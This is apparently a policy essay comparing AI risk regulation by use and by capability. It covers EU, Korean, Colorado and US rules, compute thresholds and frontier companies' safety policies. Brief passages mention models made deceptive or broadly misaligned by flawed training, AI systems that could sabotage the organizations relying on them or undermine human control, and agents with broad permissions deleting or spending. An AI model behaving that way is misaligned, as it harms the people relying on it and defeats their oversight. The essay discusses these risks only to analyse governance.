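The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining the high-risk categories, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). The Commission published draft guidelines on May 19. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the public could comment until July 23 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines won't be binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

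Some of the draft's general rules address ways of avoiding the high-risk tier. If several AI systems work together on a listed use, the European Commission would classify them as one system, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. This also applies to groups of AI agents, so a company couldn't avoid the tier by splitting a hiring tool into ten small agents. Adding human approval doesn't make a system low-risk either, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems.

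The draft is less clear about power grids. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions: its provider intends it as a safety component, its use concerns the operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the government has officially designated the organization using it as critical. Under the draft, a safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly, which excludes systems that only optimize cost or efficiency.

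The examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about distributing load, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Both descriptions could fit the same product. The second also seems to make the operator's involvement decisive, which fits poorly with the general rule that human involvement doesn't change a system's class.

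Another example is a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Service Desk acknowledges that a malfunction could lead to poor dispatch decisions and affect grid stability. It still puts the system outside the high-risk tier because the system has no direct link to the harm.

An automatic dispatcher has a more direct effect. The closest example may be road traffic, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but one that only analyzes traffic flow is not. By that comparison, a dispatcher that sends orders to power plants should be high-risk, while one that recommends a schedule to an operator might not be. But if the operator accepts nearly every recommendation, the second dispatcher could cause the same blackout as the first.

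The Commission wrote these examples before the amendment became law, and it should reconsider them in light of Article 6(1b). If it keeps requiring a direct link, some systems that could contribute to a blackout will remain in a light tier. If it drops the requirement, many forecasting tools could be classified as high-risk, including some with reliable backups. A better test would be whether the grid would stay safe if the system gave its worst possible output and nobody corrected it in time.

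Businesses and civil society groups have long disagreed about who should classify AI systems. In 2023, more than 100 civil society groups asked lawmakers to remove the Article 6(3) exemption, arguing that it would let companies decide whether the rules applied to them. Many groups also opposed the 2025 proposal to weaken the Act. Companies have mainly asked for more time and clearer definitions. The amendment gave them the delay and a narrower definition of a safety component, but it kept the registration requirement that its critics wanted.

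### South Korea, Colorado and the US government

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and lending. Because energy supply is on the list, an AI grid dispatcher can qualify whether or not it is a safety component.

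A company must check for itself whether its system is high-impact, but it can ask the science ministry to confirm. This is useful in unclear cases, though a company that expects an unwelcome answer may not ask. The penalties are mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required companies to manage the risks and assess the impact of each high-risk system. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavorable ones, and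 let them correct errors and ask for human review.

These rights help someone who has been refused a loan but not someone affected by a blackout, which involves no individual decision to appeal. Colorado's law doesn't try to cover such harms. Its narrow scope makes it simpler to apply, but also means that a company can't treat a system's exclusion from the law as evidence that the system is safe.

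An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for the US government's own AI. A federal agency's use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of electrical grids. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing for a particular use.

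Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact uses. These safeguards include testing before release, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, including those that aren't high-impact. The inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses.

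| | European Union | South Korea | Colorado, from 2027 | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the system | Its provider | The company, which can ask the ministry | The company | The agency that uses it |
| Is grid dispatch covered? | If it is a safety component | Energy supply is on the list | No | Presumed high-impact for a federal agency |
| Public record of the lowest tier | None | None | None | Yearly inventory, with exceptions |

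### What a list of uses leaves out

All four schemes depend heavily on lists of sectors or decisions, so they can miss harm that builds up elsewhere. For example, the EU's list leaves out petrol pricing and the coding that speeds up AI research.

Harm can also build up inside a listed sector without any single company meeting the conditions. Suppose 500,000 electric cars use the same software to charge when power is cheapest, each at 7 kilowatts. If the price falls and they all start at once, demand jumps by 3.5 gigawatts, which is more than the sudden imbalance of 3 gigawatts that continental Europe's grid operators keep reserves for. Under the draft guidelines, the software would be outside the high-risk infrastructure category because it is meant to save drivers money and its users are households, which no government designates as critical.

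Self-assessment makes these gaps harder to find, because a company has little reason to look for harm the rules don't cover. The rules on intimate images instead ban a system from the market if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards, even if its provider intended it for something else. That approach suits general-purpose models better than a rule based on intended purpose, but it would be hard to apply to every possible harm because these models have so many foreseeable uses.

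Sorting by use also doesn't account for how training a model for one use can change its behavior in another. Suppose a flawed grader used to train a model for compiler tuning also makes the model more deceptive in a hiring tool. The hiring tool's provider might notice during testing, but the rules for compiler tuning give the model's developer no reason to fix the grader. The EU's separate duties for general-purpose models depend on a model's capabilities rather than its use.

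Authorities also learn very little about systems in the lowest tiers. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, and they don't have to register systems outside its list of high-risk uses. A companion app like Character.AI's would mainly have to tell users they were talking to an AI, which adds little to the reminders Character.AI already gave. Regulators could try to use the ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities, but they would first have to find out about the problem.

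An inventory like the US government's would help, but covering every private use of AI would be a burden. Companies could instead report serious harm from a system in any tier. This would add no work for most compiler tuners, and regulators could use the reports to find light-tier uses that deserve another look, as they do with recall records for medical devices.

The best defense of a list is that companies can check it before they build anything. If the law instead covered every system with "significant risk", even developers of compiler tuners and ad-writing tools would have to assess their systems against a vague standard, and different authorities might reach different answers. With a list, most of these developers can quickly see that the heavy duties don't apply to them. Vague terms in the list, such as "safety component", weaken this advantage, but regulators can clarify them with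 examples, as long as the examples are consistent.

Lawmakers can also amend a list. The European Commission must review the high-risk uses every year and can add new ones without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding petrol pricing or AI research would therefore probably require legislation. The ban on intimate images took effect about a year after the Commission proposed the amending law, which is fast for EU legislation but slow compared with the release of new AI models.

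The US government's memorandum offers a way to cover new uses sooner. It lists uses that agencies are to presume are high-impact, and its general definition covers uses that nobody thought to list. Private companies would find such a definition less predictable than a closed list. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by letting companies ask for a ruling in advance, as South Korea does.

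## Rules that sort AI models by capability

A list of uses can't include those nobody has thought of, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't predict everything its customers will do with it. Some laws therefore attach duties to the model itself, as do the largest AI companies' own safety policies. These duties apply whether the model writes adverts or helps run a power grid. This approach avoids having to classify each use, but it requires someone to decide how capable the model is.

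### Three legal thresholds

Three laws measure a model's capability by the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing this risk, according to its July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025).

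Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can contest the systemic-risk label by showing that the model's actual capabilities don't justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness.

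California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The California law's main requirements are that developers publish their safety frameworks, report on their models and on critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that both states now reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%. New York's financial regulator will write the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

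| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Main extra duties | Test the model and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
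| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour, so the American fines alone would hardly deter it. Publication may matter more, because regulators, employees and journalists can hold a company to the framework it publishes.

### Why lawmakers count computation

Developers can estimate training computation before they train anything. For a typical language model, it is about

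C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights used for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A test for dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model to test.

Training computation also once predicted ability fairly well. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used in training, so ten times the computation cut the error by about 11%. But they compared models trained in similar ways, and training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that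 rate, a level of performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach would take only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. The best model under a fixed computation threshold therefore gets stronger every year.

In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its base model used 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. By DeepSeek's figures, the later training that taught it to reason added about 5% to the processor time. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while Llama 3.1, trained with more than ten times as much computation, solved 23.3%. Long reasoning helps most in subjects like mathematics, so the gap would be smaller on many other tasks.

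The EU and California both count the computation used to train a model further after its initial training. California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total is still an unreliable measure of capability, because an operation used to teach a model to reason can add far more ability than one used in initial training. Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer customers, so a developer can make a released model more capable by letting it use more computation per answer, without adding to the total.

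Distillation, training a small model on a large one's output, weakens the measure further. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and it solved 72.6% of the same competition problems. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a model of that size had reached only 47%. Much of the small model's ability came from computation spent on R1. The AI Act counts the computation used to generate such examples, but not the far larger amount used to train the model that wrote them.

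The thresholds are weakest for companies that modify someone else's model, because a modification can make a model much more dangerous without making it any more capable. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a modified model in the EU only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations instead. Training a 70-billion-weight model on the 6,000 wrong answers that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would take about 10¹⁸ operations, assuming 500 tokens per answer, which is millions of times too few to reach the threshold.

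### What the companies track

AI companies can test for dangerous abilities directly. Each of the three leading American developers has a policy that lists the abilities it tests for and the safeguards it applies if it finds them.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then plans to maintain filters, offer rewards for finding ways around them and guard the model's weights against theft. The second threshold covers help with new weapons that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. For models that cross it, the policy extends these protections to more kinds of request.

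The third threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them. It applies only to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, so it depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. The same model might fall below the threshold as a public chatbot but meet it when helping to train its successor. The fourth threshold covers AI that automates research or greatly speeds it up.

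OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, for the hacking ability of the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that a Critical rating for hacking applies to models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

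The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, along with early signs that a model could undermine human control. Before releasing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Insiders make the decision at all three companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and generally elect a majority of the board, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At OpenAI, an internal safety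 group advises, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its own governance bodies.

Insiders know the models best, but they also gain from releasing them, and their roles can be unclear to outsiders. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organizations examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the public version of a report on a model past the research threshold omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review.

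### Heavy protection for a few subjects

Once a model crosses a threshold, the companies mainly restrict requests about a few subjects, so their policies sort by subject as well as by capability. For example, a filter may stop a request about making a virus more contagious, while the same model writes adverts for anyone who asks.

Specialists sometimes need what the filters block. A vaccine researcher may have to ask about dangerous viruses, and a bank's security team may want an AI to attack the bank's own systems. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company wrote in 2024 that it planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but kept its full hacking ability for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's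 most powerful cyber capabilities*).

Vetted access gives specialists what they need without inconveniencing most customers. It also makes a specialist's account worth stealing, so the vetting has to cover how well applicants protect their accounts.

None of the four deployments considered here, including grid dispatch, falls under these subject filters. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and a regional blackout is far smaller. The companies leave harms of that size to other rules and to their customers, so a utility can't infer that a use is low-stakes just because no filter covers it.

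### A tier triggered by a forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, in which Anthropic explained that it had reached this judgment from its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not from evidence about the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's direction and the second is about a single model.

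The threshold has two alternative tests. A company could meet the first with a model that can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second applies if Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in AI capabilities within one year, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. If better methods and more computing power normally make models nine times as effective in a year, two years of progress in one would make them about 81 times as effective.

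A forecast is useful here because the evidence arrives late. If it takes six months to confirm that progress has doubled in speed, a year's worth of ordinary progress has already happened by then. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's unpublished August figures, just under the threshold of 2. A company that waited for the estimate to reach 2 would have treated a difference of 0.03 as decisive, even though the uncertainty was many times larger.

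However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't include the names of future models or the size or timing of the speed-up. A company could use the same freedom to declare too late that it has met a threshold. The EU's forecast trigger is much simpler. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold or expecting to meet it. A provider can make that forecast by applying the formula given earlier to its training plan, and the Commission can repeat the calculation.

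OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards on August 18 because of preliminary evidence about Astra, two weeks before the company settled on the Critical rating. Acting early is sensible when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm, and a company can relax them if the forecast proves wrong.

At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for recording all critical work on AI development and using AI to search the records for security threats and bad behavior by people or models. It also calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of the models' tendencies and better internal attacks on its filters. Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to a pause. The policy recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including protection against malicious employees with the highest level of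 access, but Anthropic says it can't commit to adopting those on its own.

### The dispute over capability thresholds

Critics doubt both the measure and the people who apply it. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will soon be wrong. Testing abilities directly is also hard. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. Such tests also can't show what people will do with a model's text, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the persuasive email illustrates.

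Companies can also rewrite their own rules when those rules become inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training beyond a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now regard such promises from any AI company as worthless.

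Defenders of computation thresholds, including Heim and Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), reply that computation only has to work as a first filter. It is easy to measure, regulators can learn it before a model exists, and a high threshold affects only a few rich companies. Closer tests can then show which of their models are dangerous. The EU's law follows this approach by letting providers contest the label and letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. Capability tests also identified Astra's hacking ability before any customer had stated a purpose for it, which a list of uses could not have done.

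Anthropic defends its rewrite by arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum that responds to expected criticism, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

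The defenders have the stronger argument about computation, as long as regulators adjust the threshold and use their power to designate smaller models. The critics are more convincing about company promises. Competition may explain why Anthropic dropped its promise, but it will also affect every other company's promises, so someone outside the company needs to enforce any safeguard that has to survive competition.

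### The same deployments under both kinds of rule

Sorting by use and sorting by capability go wrong in different places.

| Deployment | Sorting by use | Sorting by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model that predicts sepsis in a hospital | Heavy safeguards | None, although a missed case can kill a patient |
| Strong model that writes adverts | Light rules | Safeguards meant mainly for other uses |
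| Strong model running as an office agent with broad permissions | Light rules, although it could delete or spend a great deal | Safeguards on the model, but none on its permissions |

Hospitals need rules based on how an AI model is used. Epic's sepsis tool missed two-thirds of cases, yet it was far too simple to come near any capability threshold. A more capable model might well have been safer, so a low capability rating can even mean higher risk.

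Sorting AI models by capability can add unnecessary costs for advert tools, and the amount depends on the safeguard. In the earlier example, a safeguard that prevented half of an advert tool's failures saved €10,000 a year. If the tool uses €100,000 of computing a year, a filter that adds 1% costs €1,000 and is worth having. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. At that rate, the same protection would cost €20,000, twice what it saves.

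Sorting by use tends to miss the office agent because its description sounds harmless. Sorting by capability catches the agent's model, but it treats an agent that can only read a calendar the same as one that controls the company's cloud account.

A company could apply safeguards whenever sorting by use or sorting by capability flags a deployment as dangerous. As an illustration, suppose it has 1,000 deployments, 100 of them dangerous. Sorting by use misses 12 dangerous deployments and needlessly guards 90 harmless ones, while sorting by capability misses 20 and needlessly guards 135. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, using both misses only two or three dangerous deployments but needlessly guards about 212 harmless ones. With safeguards at €200,000 each, using both costs about €26 million a year more than sorting by use alone and protects about ten more dangerous deployments.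 The extra spending is worthwhile if safeguards would prevent a loss of more than about €2.7 million in each of those ten.

Dividing the work between the developer and its customers would cost less. The developer can test a model once for everyone, so a €10 million evaluation shared among 10,000 customers costs each of them €1,000. Each customer then checks only what the developer can't see, mainly the permissions that customer has given the model and the harm a failure would do. The developer and customers have to share their findings, because a customer who assumes the developer has covered everything may repeat Boeing's mistake of relying on an untested assumption.

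Capability thresholds and lists of high-risk uses can also miss the same system. For example, a small distilled model used as an internal tool with access to a company's payment system falls below the thresholds and outside the lists. If the company guarded every system flagged by either method, it would still leave this one unguarded, and it would find the danger only by looking at the tool's permissions.
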